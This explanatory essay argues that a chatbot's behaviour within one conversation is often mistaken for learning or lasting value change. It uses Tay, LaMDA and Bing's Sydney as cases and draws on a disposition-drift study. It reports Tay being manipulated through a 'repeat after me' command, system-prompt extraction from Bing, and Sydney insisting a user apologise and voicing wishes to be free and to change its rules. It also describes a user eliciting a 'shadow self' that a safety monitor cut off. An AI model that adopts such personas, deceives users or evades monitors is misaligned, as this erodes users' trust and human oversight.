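# Mistaking a chatbot's behaviour in one conversation for learning or a lasting change of values

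## Where a chatbot keeps what it seems to remember

The best-known chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Users often notice a chatbot's manner change during a conversation. It may start out helpful and turn hostile, affectionate or remorseful, and users and reporters then say that it has learned something or that its values have changed. The most famous example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney in some conversations and alarmed several of the journalists who tried it in February 2023.

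A claim that a conversation changed a chatbot in a lasting way can be partly checked, because the change must be stored somewhere, such as in a file, in a database or on a web page. Anything left by earlier events that can affect a later reply is usually called state. A chatbot's state can be in only a few places, which differ greatly in how long they last and whom they affect.

### How a reply comes about

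A chatbot's text is produced by a model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model responds to any given text. Training sets them, and ordinary chatting does not change them. Engineers call the weights frozen because they stay the same until the developer installs a new version.

The model takes some text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". A chat works the same way. The software formats the exchange as a script with parts for the user and the assistant, and the model supplies the assistant's next lines.

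The model does not store the conversation. Willison explains that it starts from the same blank slate each time it runs, so the software around it has to resend the entire conversation with every new message. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in its developer documentation that each request for text is "independent and stateless". The company also sells developers a service that stores the conversation for them, but it still bills all the earlier text as input to each new reply. Providers do keep some intermediate calculations for a short while to avoid repeating them, but these are calculations on the same text that the software will send again.

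So everything that bears on a reply fits into one line:

p(reply | system prompt, saved memory, retrieved text, conversation so far; weights)

The letter p stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The terms between the bar and the semicolon make up the context, which is all the text the model is given when it writes a reply. The system prompt contains instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It can run to hundreds of lines, and users normally do not see it. Saved memory consists of notes or summaries of earlier chats, which the software stores outside the model and inserts into later chats. Retrieved text is anything the software has fetched from outside, such as search results. The conversation so far includes the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies. The weights come after the semicolon because they are not text and, unlike the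 context, are the same for every user and every message.

The line describes a spread of possible replies, and the software draws one of them token by token. It picks a token at random according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If c is the context, the probability of a reply with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on is therefore the product p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | c, t₁) × p(t₃ | c, t₁, t₂), continued to the last token. A chance turn of phrase early in a reply thus becomes part of the text from which the model generates the rest of the reply and the rest of the conversation.

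The context has a maximum length. OpenAI lists the limit for one version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the model no longer receives some of the early details, and users experience this as forgetting.

### The stateless function and the product around it

Simon Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, recommends thinking of a language model as a "stateless function". A function here is a rule that turns an input into an output, and it is stateless if nothing carries over from one use to the next. The square-root key on a pocket calculator is stateless, so using it doesn't make it better at square roots. A chatbot's input is the whole conversation plus the new message, and opening a new chat clears that input.

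Willison gives two good reasons why people expect a chatbot to learn from their conversations. Chatbots imitate human conversation partners, who constantly update what they know from what they are told. Computers also have excellent memories, so it seems obvious that a chatbot would keep every detail. He had heard from people who wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot. To counter this expectation, he quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, on how the company runs its model Claude. Tens of thousands of identical servers load the same file, which "never changes and is immutable once loaded". Anyone who claimed that a conversation had altered the model would have to say which of those copies it had altered.

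Within a year, Willison (2025) corrected this account in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, conceding that it no longer holds for people whose ChatGPT can draw on their past chats. OpenAI introduced this feature in April 2025. Shortly afterwards, Willison uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked for a picture of it in a pelican costume. The picture had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", the town in California where he lives. He had not asked for a sign, and when he asked where it came from, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned the place before. As far as he could establish from another researcher's investigation, the software keeps a detailed summary of a user's past conversations and adds it to the context of each new chat.

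The model still kept nothing between conversations after April 2025, but the product now saved information and added it to the model's later input. Most confusion on this subject comes from applying what is true of the model to the product, or the reverse. For example, "It forgets everything when you close the window" is true of the model but false of ChatGPT when memory is on.

Interviews with users show the same mix-up. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 people in China how they thought ChatGPT's memory feature worked. Some believed that memory lasts only within one dialogue. Others thought it was further training, in which the company feeds their chats into the model, perhaps permanently and perhaps where other users could access them. A third group, often with some technical background, described something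 close to the real mechanism, in which the software extracts or summarises points from a chat and stores them separately. Many said they did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature. The volunteers were few and nearly all in their early or mid-twenties, so the interviews cannot show how common each belief is in the population. They do show that these beliefs coexist and that education offers little protection against the mistaken ones.

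### Five places

The terms of the formula are also a list of the places where state can be kept.

| Place | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation so far | Until the user closes or resets the chat, or until it outgrows the context limit | One chat | The user, with each message; the chatbot's own replies also add to it |
| Saved memory | Until the user deletes it or the software rewrites it | One user, in every chat with memory on | The user; the software that writes the notes; the developer |
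| Retrieved web text | On the web, as long as the page stays up; in the context, for one chat at most | Anyone whose question brings up the page | Whoever controls the page; the developer, through the search tool |
| System prompt | Until the developer rewrites it | Everyone who uses the product | The developer |
| Weights | Until the developer installs a new version, often months later | Everyone who uses the model | The developer, by training |

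Researchers who survey the subject classify memory in similar ways. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, classify each kind by where it is stored, how long it persists, how it is written and read, and how far it can be controlled. They count even text in the current context as memory, but add that such text does not automatically become long-term memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a more recent survey, frames persistence in the way most useful here, as whether a memory survives beyond the current conversation or task.

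Zhang, Li and colleagues note that specialists disagree about whether a fetched document is external memory or part of the context. It seems sensible to treat a document as external memory until the software fetches it, and as part of the context after that. A web page exists whether or not a chatbot fetches it, but it affects a reply only once the software has copied it into the context. Text from one conversation can therefore reappear in a later one if somebody publishes the transcript and a search finds it.

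A user adds to the conversation with every message. She can also add to saved memory fairly easily, and to the web by publishing something. But she can't change the system prompt or the weights, however long or upsetting the conversation becomes, because that takes a decision by the developer.

### A blunt chatbot, followed through five situations

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her name is Nadia and asks it to be blunt. The chatbot agrees. She then asks what it thinks of her plan to open a third café. The software sends the model the system prompt, her first message, the chatbot's agreement and the new question. The model's reply addresses her as Nadia and tells her the plan will lose money. The earlier messages in that text explain both the use of her name and the bluntness, and the model's weights have not changed during the conversation.

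The next day she opens a new chat with memory switched off and asks the same question. Now the conversation term holds only that question and the memory term is empty. She gets the chatbot's ordinary manner, with some encouragement first and the doubts about cash flow further down, and no "Nadia". It would be natural for her to feel that the chatbot has gone back on its word. But the promise was a line in a transcript, and the transcript is no longer in the context. (Had she put her request into ChatGPT's custom instructions, a separate box for standing guidance, it would be another matter, because the software supplies those separately.)

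With memory on, the new chat can begin differently. During the first conversation, the software may have saved a note that the user's name is Nadia and that she prefers blunt answers, and it now places this note in the context before her first message. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the feature does not retain every detail of every conversation. It also describes behaviour that could easily mislead Nadia. A separately saved note survives if she deletes the first chat. If she switches memory off, her old chats remain, and the software may create new notes from them when she switches it on again. The chatbot would then use her name and answer bluntly again after months of not doing so, although the model never changed. ChatGPT may even use the name on her account if she never mentioned it in a chat.

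Another user, Omar, asks the same model about his own café. Nothing that Nadia typed is in his context, so the chatbot answers him in its ordinary manner. In *AI doesn't really 'learn'*, Riemer and Peter (2025) make the same point about facts, noting that a user who corrects a chatbot's mistake has not corrected it for anybody else. If Omar borrowed Nadia's account, though, he would probably find the chatbot rather rude, because the note belongs to the account and the software can't tell that it describes Nadia's feelings and not his.

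Finally, the developer releases a new model. The notes are stored outside the model, so the new one can receive them just as the old one did. Its replies may well differ in bluntness, since different weights turn the same note into different text. With memory off, the new model has nothing about Nadia to go on, unless her chats were used in training. For personal accounts, OpenAI says that it may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Willison thinks this is why nobody can flatly assure users that the company does not train on what they type. He doubts that developers put all chats into the next training run, since they do not want low-quality or private text, but they are secretive and he admits that he does not know. Even if developers do train on chats, Nadia's would be one example among a vast number, and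 a developer would have had to choose to use it. It is more likely that users affect the next model collectively. If very many of them reward a certain manner and the developer trains on their feedback, the model may adopt that manner with everyone.

### Three things people call learning

"It learned to be blunt with me" could mean that the model adapted to text in its context, that the software stored a note, or that training changed the weights. People and companies use "learn" for all three. OpenAI writes in *Dreaming*, its announcement of a new version of ChatGPT's memory, that memory helps ChatGPT "learn your preferences" and that a background process lets it "learn from many conversations". Both phrases refer to writing and updating notes.

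Chatbots can adapt to their context. A model given a few worked examples of a task its training never covered will often continue the task correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of such systems, describes it as "ephemeral and memoryless", in contrast with continual learning, where the adaptation persists. Since models can adapt within a conversation, saying flatly that chatbots do not learn goes a little too far. Riemer and Peter come close to saying so, on the ground that training is how a model gets built and not how it works. They are right about the weights, but their account poorly describes what a user sees in a long conversation, where the replies do adapt to what she has said.

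A result from Google Research complicates the picture further. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the basic building block of these models, in which one component (attention) gathers information from the context and passes it to a second component with weights of its own. They show that running the block with a context gives the same output as running it without the context but with slightly different weights in the second component. Write W for the actual weights, c for the context and x for the rest of the input. Roughly, then:

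output(c, x; W) = output(x; W + ΔW(c))

Here ΔW(c) is a small adjustment, with a simple mathematical form, that one can calculate from the context. The two sides of the equation describe the same calculation, and the stored weights don't change. The adjustment depends on c, so it disappears when the conversation leaves the context. But while the conversation lasts, its influence can be equivalent to a small amount of retraining, which is why it looks like learning from the outside.

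To developers, training means changing the weights. Willison describes two broad phases. First, a developer runs terabytes of text through the model over months, which can cost millions of dollars. Then the developer adjusts the model so that its replies are useful to people. Later, smaller adjustments are called fine-tuning. Some systems do update themselves while in use (Riemer and Peter mention Netflix's recommendations), but they typically handle a single narrow task.

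### Apparent changes of mind

Chance can also make a chatbot seem to have changed its views when no conversation has changed anything. Because the software samples each reply, the same question in the same context can get different answers. If a model answers "yes" to a question 85% of the time and "no" the rest, its answers in two separate chats will disagree about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26). It is therefore ordinary to get "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday, though a user may well look for an explanation in something she said on Monday.

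The other is a change that the developer makes without telling anyone. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about changes to their systems after release. Such changes can affect the weights, the system prompt, the retrieval of outside text, or the routing that decides which model handles a request. Seven of the companies run both a chatbot and a service for developers, and none of the seven discloses which dated version of its model the chatbot is using at a given time. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its model to developers under the name "deepseek-chat", which stayed the same for nineteen months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases. The possible changes that Abraham and Bucknall list even include replacing one model with another in the middle of a session. They worked from public documents and ordinary access,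 so they cannot say how often that happens. Still, a user who finds her chatbot colder than last week may be talking to a different model, switched for reasons unrelated to her.

### What a lasting value change would be

A lasting value change is a change in what a model tends to favour that appears across many new conversations that don't include the text that first produced it. If a chatbot is hostile in one long chat and normal in the next, its manner drifted as the text of that conversation piled up, while its weights stayed the same. If it is hostile in every chat with one user and the hostility stops when she deletes her saved notes, the notes caused it. A new system prompt can change a product's behaviour for everyone overnight, which may be serious, but the developer can undo the change by deleting a paragraph, and the underlying model still favours what it did before.

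One also has to distinguish a change from a disposition. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of context, and it is present even when nothing triggers it. A model that turns sullen after forty insulting messages may have had that tendency since its release, and the insults may only have revealed it. Showing a change requires knowing how the model responded to the same treatment beforehand, which reports of strange conversations almost never include.

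Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comes closer than most to showing what good evidence of change would look like. He tested two small, openly available models on, among other things, whether they turn down chances to gain more resources or freedom than their task requires. He put each of 30 such questions in six different wordings, so that no result would depend on a single phrasing. He then ran a "null test", putting all the questions to the same unchanged model twice. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about three percentage points between the two rounds, even with 180 prompts in each. Any claimed change has to be larger than that, so a single startling reply cannot show that a model has changed.

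Kaplan also produced a real change on purpose by fine-tuning one of the models on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. Its share of acceptable answers on the resource questions, which are unrelated to medicine, fell 12 points below that of a copy he had trained on correct answers. The gap grew to 43 points when he switched off the step-by-step reasoning the model does before answering. This was a lasting value change in the full sense, because the weights were new and the model had a different tendency in fresh conversations that contained none of the harmful advice. For comparison, he left the weights unchanged and placed 100 medical exchanges in the context before each question. With the model's reasoning on, making all of those answers harmful produced little or no shift on the resource questions, though the test would probably have detected a shift of 2.5 points. This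 comparison covers only one small model and one kind of text, and *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that the views a model states do shift as its context grows.

Tests for a lasting change must also account for the setting. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that a model's values are better described as a probability distribution than as a fixed point, and distinguishes a latent core from the values a particular output expresses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collects reasons to expect that a model's expressed preferences will shift with the setting in which a company deploys it. If a chatbot answers differently in a search engine in March and in a companion app in June, the difference may therefore come from the settings alone. Anyone claiming a lasting change needs to hold the setting constant or, better, find the same shift in several settings.

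An ordinary user cannot check much of this. She can open a fresh chat with memory off, but she cannot see the system prompt or confirm which version of the model she has. Kaplan rules out asking the chatbot whether it has changed, because a model's description of itself comes from the same weights that may have changed. The developer is in a much better position, since it knows whether it has replaced the weights and can run the old and new ones on the same questions.

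## Tay in 2016 and LaMDA in 2022: two earlier claims that a chatbot was learning

Two famous claims that a chatbot was learning from its users predate the Bing chatbot. In March 2016 news sites reported that Twitter users had taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to be racist in less than a day. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, announced that the company's LaMDA system was sentient, and said that he had been teaching it to meditate and that it was making progress. Only the two companies could check what their systems had stored, so nearly everyone else argued from what the chatbots had written.

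### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Its developers wanted it to sound like a 19-year-old American girl and to amuse people aged 18 to 24. They also advertised it as a system that learned. "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," Microsoft wrote on the bot's about page, which GeekWire quoted on launch day. Walker (2016) reported in the magazine *Reason* that one of the developers had told BuzzFeed News much the same.

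At 11 that morning, users of a 4chan message board popular with trolls opened a thread about the new bot. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that reconstructed the day from tweets and 4chan threads, reports that they spent the first few hours baiting Tay more or less at random and got little except laughs. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on an undocumented command. If a message began with "repeat after me", Tay would repeat whatever came next. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

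Shortly after midnight Tay signed off with a tweet that began "c u soon humans need sleep now". Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and gave the press two rather different explanations. One statement said "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which suggests that the bot had learned bad behaviour. In another, which appears in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which would fit a bot that was following users' instructions.

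Microsoft apologised that Friday in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company said that it had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but *Exploring Possibility Space* complained that Microsoft did not acknowledge the command. The BBC's *Tay* nevertheless took the apology to make clear that the bot's views were "a result of nurture, not nature". It added that Microsoft had by then taken Tay off Twitter for the foreseeable future.

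### Copied tweets and unprompted ones

The headline of The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) gives the popular version of the story, but the article is more careful. Its reporter searched through Tay's tweets, which numbered more than 96,000, and found that many of the nastiest were words users had asked Tay to repeat.

A tweet that Tay copied on command is not evidence of learning. To obey "repeat after me", software needs only the message it has just received, and it can discard that message as soon as it has replied. The tweet itself remained, and trolls took screenshots and shared them. According to *Exploring Possibility Space*, some news stories used these screenshots instead of the original threads, so their readers could not see whether the command had come immediately before the tweet.

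But the command does not explain everything Tay said. During an unremarkable chat with Tay, one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. The bot replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within a span of 15 hours, it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also tweeted "i love feminism now". When users sent it the name Bruce Jenner, it praised Caitlyn Jenner in one reply and mocked her in another. The Verge found that nobody had asked it to repeat either remark.

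The Verge concluded that some of what people were telling Tay seemed to be "sinking in". Others went further. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, wrote on its website that Tay first repeated what trolls said and then "learned" to say such things without goading. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) said the bot had proved beyond doubt that it could learn something. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* was one of the few early reports to say it was unclear how much Tay had learned, which still seems right.

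### Did Tay learn from its users?

An unprompted offensive tweet could come from text that Microsoft collected before the launch, or from text that users sent on launch day and the software kept and reused. Only the second would be the kind of learning the headlines described. It would also require the software to reuse stored text across users, because the trolls' messages would have to affect its replies to other people.

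There is decent evidence that some of Tay's problems predated its launch. Microsoft said on Tay's about page that the bot's main source was anonymised public data that had been "modeled, cleaned and filtered" by the team, a description quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. The blogger Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, doubted that the cleaning had worked. He found that one of Tay's seemingly witty replies was identical to a reply posted a month earlier, and he expected that most of the replies that drew attention, clever or offensive, would turn out to be near-copies of old ones. On his account, Tay was toxic before its release and may have learned nothing afterwards.

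The volume of tweets supports him. Suppose Tay's original data led it to write something offensive, without encouragement, in one reply out of a thousand. Its 96,000 tweets would then include about 96 such replies, and people all over Twitter were looking for them. We would therefore expect a few dozen startling screenshots even if the bot never changed.

Still, Smerity gives an example where he would need a count. He had no access to the software either, and says he is guessing when he suggests that Tay resembled a Google conversational model that generated replies word by word. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft and called it a search engine. A search engine would explain the duplicated reply, but nobody has verified who the commenter was.

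The evidence that Tay learned from trolls is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Later writers tend to rely on IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), which reports that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. Its only example is the Gervais tweet, but nothing in that tweet had to come from a troll that day. Exploring Possibility Space interprets the tweet as an ordinary machine-made muddle that joined Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism because they often occur together in a large body of text. The same sentence pattern could as easily have produced a claim that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity.

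The blog's author originally wrote that phrases fed to Tay through "repeat after me" entered its language system and came out again in later conversations. He then looked for an example, and by 5:25 that afternoon he had added a note withdrawing the claim because he had found no case in which Tay reused a planted phrase. This is probably the most useful evidence about Tay that anyone outside Microsoft collected, though he was searching alone through a heavily deleted timeline and could easily have missed something.

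It was still plausible that Tay had learned from its users, because some chatbots in 2016 did store what users typed. The same blog quotes a software developer who ran one, and his bot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. His logs let him trace the change to a single vitriolic user. The racism faded over several months as other people talked to the bot.

### What Microsoft disclosed

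Much of what Microsoft told the public concerned a different kind of storage, namely records of users and their conversations. It tied the promise that Tay would get smarter to an experience "personalized for you". Fortune (2016) reported that the bot would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported that Tay could keep a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status, and might build a simple profile from them, which the user could delete. Microsoft might also retain anonymised conversations for up to a year. A spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products".

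A profile of this sort is what the previous section called saved memory. It could make Tay greet a returning user by her nickname, but a troll's profile would not make Tay insult a stranger. The retained conversations might shape another product months later. Neither would make Tay produce racist replies to everyone within a day. For that, Tay would have needed to add users' messages, within hours, to the language it used with everyone. Microsoft did not explain in its launch material, its statements or its apology whether Tay did this.

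The company also had rules that overrode the bot's own output. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* recounts that the company had prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom police had put in a chokehold. So staff wrote some of Tay's replies, users supplied others through the command, and the rest came from a process that outsiders could only guess at.

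In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, released a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems with help from 11 other organisations. It lists Tay as a case of data poisoning, which means corrupting a system through its training data. The entry, which survives in a copy at Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, states that the bot "used the interactions with its twitter users as training data" and that a coordinated attack corrupted that data. This is the strongest evidence that Tay learned from its users, since Microsoft helped to publish the catalogue and presumably knew how its own bot worked. But the entry cites only Microsoft's 2016 apology and the *IEEE Spectrum* article, and does not mention anyone having seen Tay's logs.

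Later versions became more confident without adding evidence. In the wording of MITRE's successor catalogue, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, Tay repeated the abuse it had internalised "during interactions with innocent users", which closely follows *IEEE Spectrum*. In July 2026, INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, listed Tay among its prominent real-world cases of data poisoning. The only concrete example that any of the three seems to rest on is a joke about Ricky Gervais, though a reader who finds the claim in all three might reasonably think that each body had looked into it.

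The opposite view has also been exaggerated. In February 2023, a commentator on Bing's chatbot dismissed the Tay story as almost entirely a fake-news narrative driven by the media and Twitter. That is fair to the copied tweets and the headlines, but it goes too far as a claim about the software, because not finding reused phrases doesn't show that the software never reused any.

A simple experiment in March 2016 could have nearly settled whether Tay was learning from its users. Someone could have sent Tay an odd invented phrase many times from one group of accounts, then asked about the same subject from accounts that had never used it. If the phrase had appeared in Tay's answers to the second group, and had never appeared in its answers before the experiment, that would have shown that Tay stored it somewhere all users shared. Microsoft took Tay offline before anyone published such a test,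 and only Microsoft has records that could replace it.

### Lemoine's meditation lessons

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a modern language model that Google trained on 1.56 trillion words from web forums, Wikipedia and other public text (Read, *Is LaMDA Mount Everest?*). Lemoine's job was to test it for prejudice, for instance against particular religions (Michigan Public, *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'*, 2022). Over many conversations, he came to believe that he was dealing with a person.

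Lemoine published a transcript without permission, and Google put him on leave. *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* (Story, 2022) lists what he said LaMDA wanted, including being asked for consent before experiments, being treated as an employee, and learning transcendental meditation. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu report that Google strongly denied LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine still held the same view of its abilities when Mind Matters (2023) interviewed him the following year. He called LaMDA "qualitatively more advanced" than GPT-3, the best-known language model before ChatGPT.

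Whether LaMDA was sentient is a separate question from whether it learned, since a system might have experiences during a conversation and retain nothing afterwards. The claim that LaMDA was making progress in meditation is narrower and easier to examine, because progress would require it to retain something from one lesson to the next.

Lemoine's lessons could have carried over between sessions in three ways. Google might have retrained the model on his conversations between lessons, though that would have been an odd thing to do with one tester's chats. It might have given LaMDA a store of notes about earlier sessions. Or Lemoine might have carried the lessons over himself by mentioning them. The transcript he published does not show that Google retrained the model or gave it notes. It can't rule out those possibilities, since LaMDA was an internal system and outsiders did not know exactly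 what was attached to it.

The third route requires only a leading question. Suppose Lemoine opened a new session by asking LaMDA whether its meditation had been going any better. The question implies that LaMDA has been meditating and has found it difficult, and that Lemoine hopes for improvement. A model that continues text plausibly will then probably write what a student of meditation would say, perhaps that it is getting a little easier but stray thoughts keep intruding. Each session would produce a new report of modest progress, and Lemoine, who did remember the earlier sessions, would have read the reports as a continuous course of study.

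This is a reconstruction, and the lessons may have gone differently. But Lemoine could easily have tested the alternative by giving LaMDA a random word at the end of one lesson and asking for it, without any hint, at the start of the next. Or a colleague could have opened a new session and told LaMDA that it had given up meditation months ago. If LaMDA agreed, its earlier reports of progress would have been very little evidence of learning.

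Lemoine had a better argument available in the consistency of LaMDA's interests. His interview document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, credits it with a rich inner life of "introspection, meditation and imagination". ZDNet's sceptical review, *Sentient?*, also found that LaMDA's text kept returning to meditation, mindfulness and being helpful, and compared it to a weakly written part in a play. The review adds that Google had paid people to rate the model's candidate replies, and suggests that this may have shaped its manner.

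A chatbot can be consistent across sessions without memory, though, because a tendency to talk about mindfulness that came from training would show up in every session. If LaMDA had such a tendency, that may be why meditation seemed to Lemoine a natural thing to teach it, but the tendency would not explain improvement.

### An interview made from several sessions

Lemoine's published interview with LaMDA was edited together from several sessions that he and a collaborator had held with it. Without visible breaks between the sessions, LaMDA seems to be a single character that keeps its opinions throughout, and readers can't tell where the model started afresh.

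The edits also affect what LaMDA appears to volunteer. In the version at e-flux (2022), it introduces itself as a knowledgeable, friendly and always helpful language model. A few lines later, Lemoine says he assumes that it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether this is true. "Absolutely," it replies. That prompt is one of several marked "[edited]", so LaMDA was answering a somewhat different wording. Even the published question is strongly leading. LaMDA's answer would be much less impressive if it had agreed just as warmly that it was *not* sentient when asked that way.

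### Which mistake was more reasonable

Microsoft told people that Tay was learning, both before the launch went wrong and afterwards, and programs that learned in that way existed. Journalists who concluded that Tay was learning can be criticised for not looking at the copied tweets, but they were relying on a claim about how the product worked, and they may have been right. Ingram (2016), writing in *Fortune*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning", which was not reckless given what Microsoft had published.

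Lemoine's evidence for LaMDA's progress in meditation was mainly what LaMDA said in conversation. That is a poor source on this point, as an earlier exchange with Tay illustrates. Ftrain's *Tay This Week's It Bot* describes the writer asking Tay what database it used. "Talking with humans is my only way to learn," it answered. He asked whether the database was SQL Server, a Microsoft product, and the bot replied, "it is pretty addicting?" The first answer sounds like inside information and the second like nonsense, but the same program produced both, and neither is evidence of where it kept its data. The writer nevertheless went on to state as fact that Tay copied users' phrases into a database and rearranged them.

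Lemoine knew more about Google's systems than his critics in the press did, but he based his claim about the lessons on what LaMDA told him. If he had pointed to a file of notes, or to a schedule on which Google retrained the model, he would have deserved the same benefit of the doubt on that claim as the reporters who covered Tay.

### The Tay story and Bing

When Bing's chatbot turned hostile in February 2023, Tay was the obvious precedent. Microsoft had again released a chatbot with a youthful manner, and people had again made it say alarming things within days. Writers who mentioned Tay usually repeated the familiar account that the public had taught it to misbehave. Readers who applied that account to Bing would conclude that hostile users were making the chatbot more hostile to whoever used it next.

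Comparing Sydney to Tay is fair as a criticism of Microsoft, which had twice released a product that ordinary users could push into embarrassing behaviour almost at once. As an explanation of Sydney's behaviour, the comparison relies on a mechanism that nobody had established even for Tay, and Sydney was built quite differently. The commentator who dismissed the Tay story as fake news thought that Sydney's "learning" was real, because Bing could search the web and find what people had written about it. Tay's critics in 2016 had no reason to consider that route.

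## Sydney within a single conversation

Bing could read the web, but most of the behaviour that made Sydney famous happened within single conversations, and the text of those conversations explains much of it.

Microsoft announced the chatbot on 7 February 2023 and let in a limited group of testers. It ran on a model from OpenAI, and Sydney was a codename left over from development. By 9 February a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, had got it to print its system prompt, which Microsoft called the metaprompt and later confirmed as genuine. On 12 February the chatbot argued with a Reddit user about what year it was. The next day another user, yaosio, posted screenshots in which it seemed to discover that it had lost its memory. On the evening of 14 February Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for two hours. The *Times* published his column and the transcript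 on 16 February and, as Fortune (2023) noted, put the story on its front page. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply.

The argument about the year shows how a conversation can go wrong without provocation. The user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) quotes Bing's answer that the release date, 16 December 2022, was "in the future", although the same reply gave the current date as 12 February 2023. The system prompt gave the model's knowledge cutoff as sometime in 2021, so its training text presumably described the film as still to come. In the passage Willison copied, Bing then resolved the contradiction by changing the year to 2022. After that, every correction from the user contradicted something already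 in the context, so a reply consistent with the context had to treat him as mistaken, and Bing eventually told him to apologise.

### Roose's two hours, in order

Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots of people testing the chatbot's limits and set out to test them too. His column, which The Irish Times also ran as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), describes a "split personality" consisting of a cheerful search assistant and a moody teenager called Sydney. He writes that at one point Sydney declared "out of nowhere" that it loved him.

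The transcript doesn't support this. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reproduces it with a commentary comparing the chatbot to an improvising actor, who has to accept whatever a partner proposes and add to it. Roose sent 61 messages, and the chatbot declared its love in reply to the 44th. Most of the 43 earlier messages had made that declaration more likely.

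When Roose began, the context already contained a system prompt that used the name Sydney in nearly every line and told the chatbot not to reveal it. Roose knew the name from the leak, and in his third message he asked whether the codename was Sydney. Bing replied, "How did you know that?" The conversation itself now contained the name and the idea that it was a secret.

Roose then asked about feelings. Bing said it didn't want to change any of its rules. When he asked what ability it would like to have, it chose seeing images, which the system prompt mentions as something the chat box can't display. Bing described itself as calm, but when Roose asked what stressed it out, it wrote that rude and manipulative users made it "sad and angry". He asked for an example, and Bing described somebody who had wanted a joke that would hurt a group of people. The system prompt has a rule about such jokes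 in nearly the same words, so the story was probably the rule retold as an anecdote. After 14 messages the tone was still friendly, but Bing's replies now described a character with feelings, a grievance and a past.

In his 15th message, Roose brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of themselves that people hide and repress. Bing looked the term up and doubted that it had one. Then it suggested that its shadow self might be the part that wanted to see images, wished to change its rules, or felt stressed, sad or angry. The images and the anger came from Bing's earlier answers. The idea of changing its rules came from a question Roose had asked, and Bing had answered that it didn't want to change them. Roose repeated the wishes about images and rules back to Bing and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible". Bing's reply opened with a warning that this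 was "not the real me". It included the wish to see images and the lines that newspapers quoted most, such as "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive". Roose told Bing that he liked its honesty and asked it to keep going.

When Roose asked what destructive acts the shadow self might enjoy, Bing began a list, but a stock apology replaced it. A separate program seems to have been checking the output. The same thing happened when Roose tried again, and he asked why Bing had stopped answering. Bing wrote that it had "felt uncomfortable". After a later deletion, he asked what had triggered "a safety override", and Bing explained that a safety override is a system that monitors its output. Each explanation followed the wording of the question, and only the second mentioned the program that probably deleted the text.

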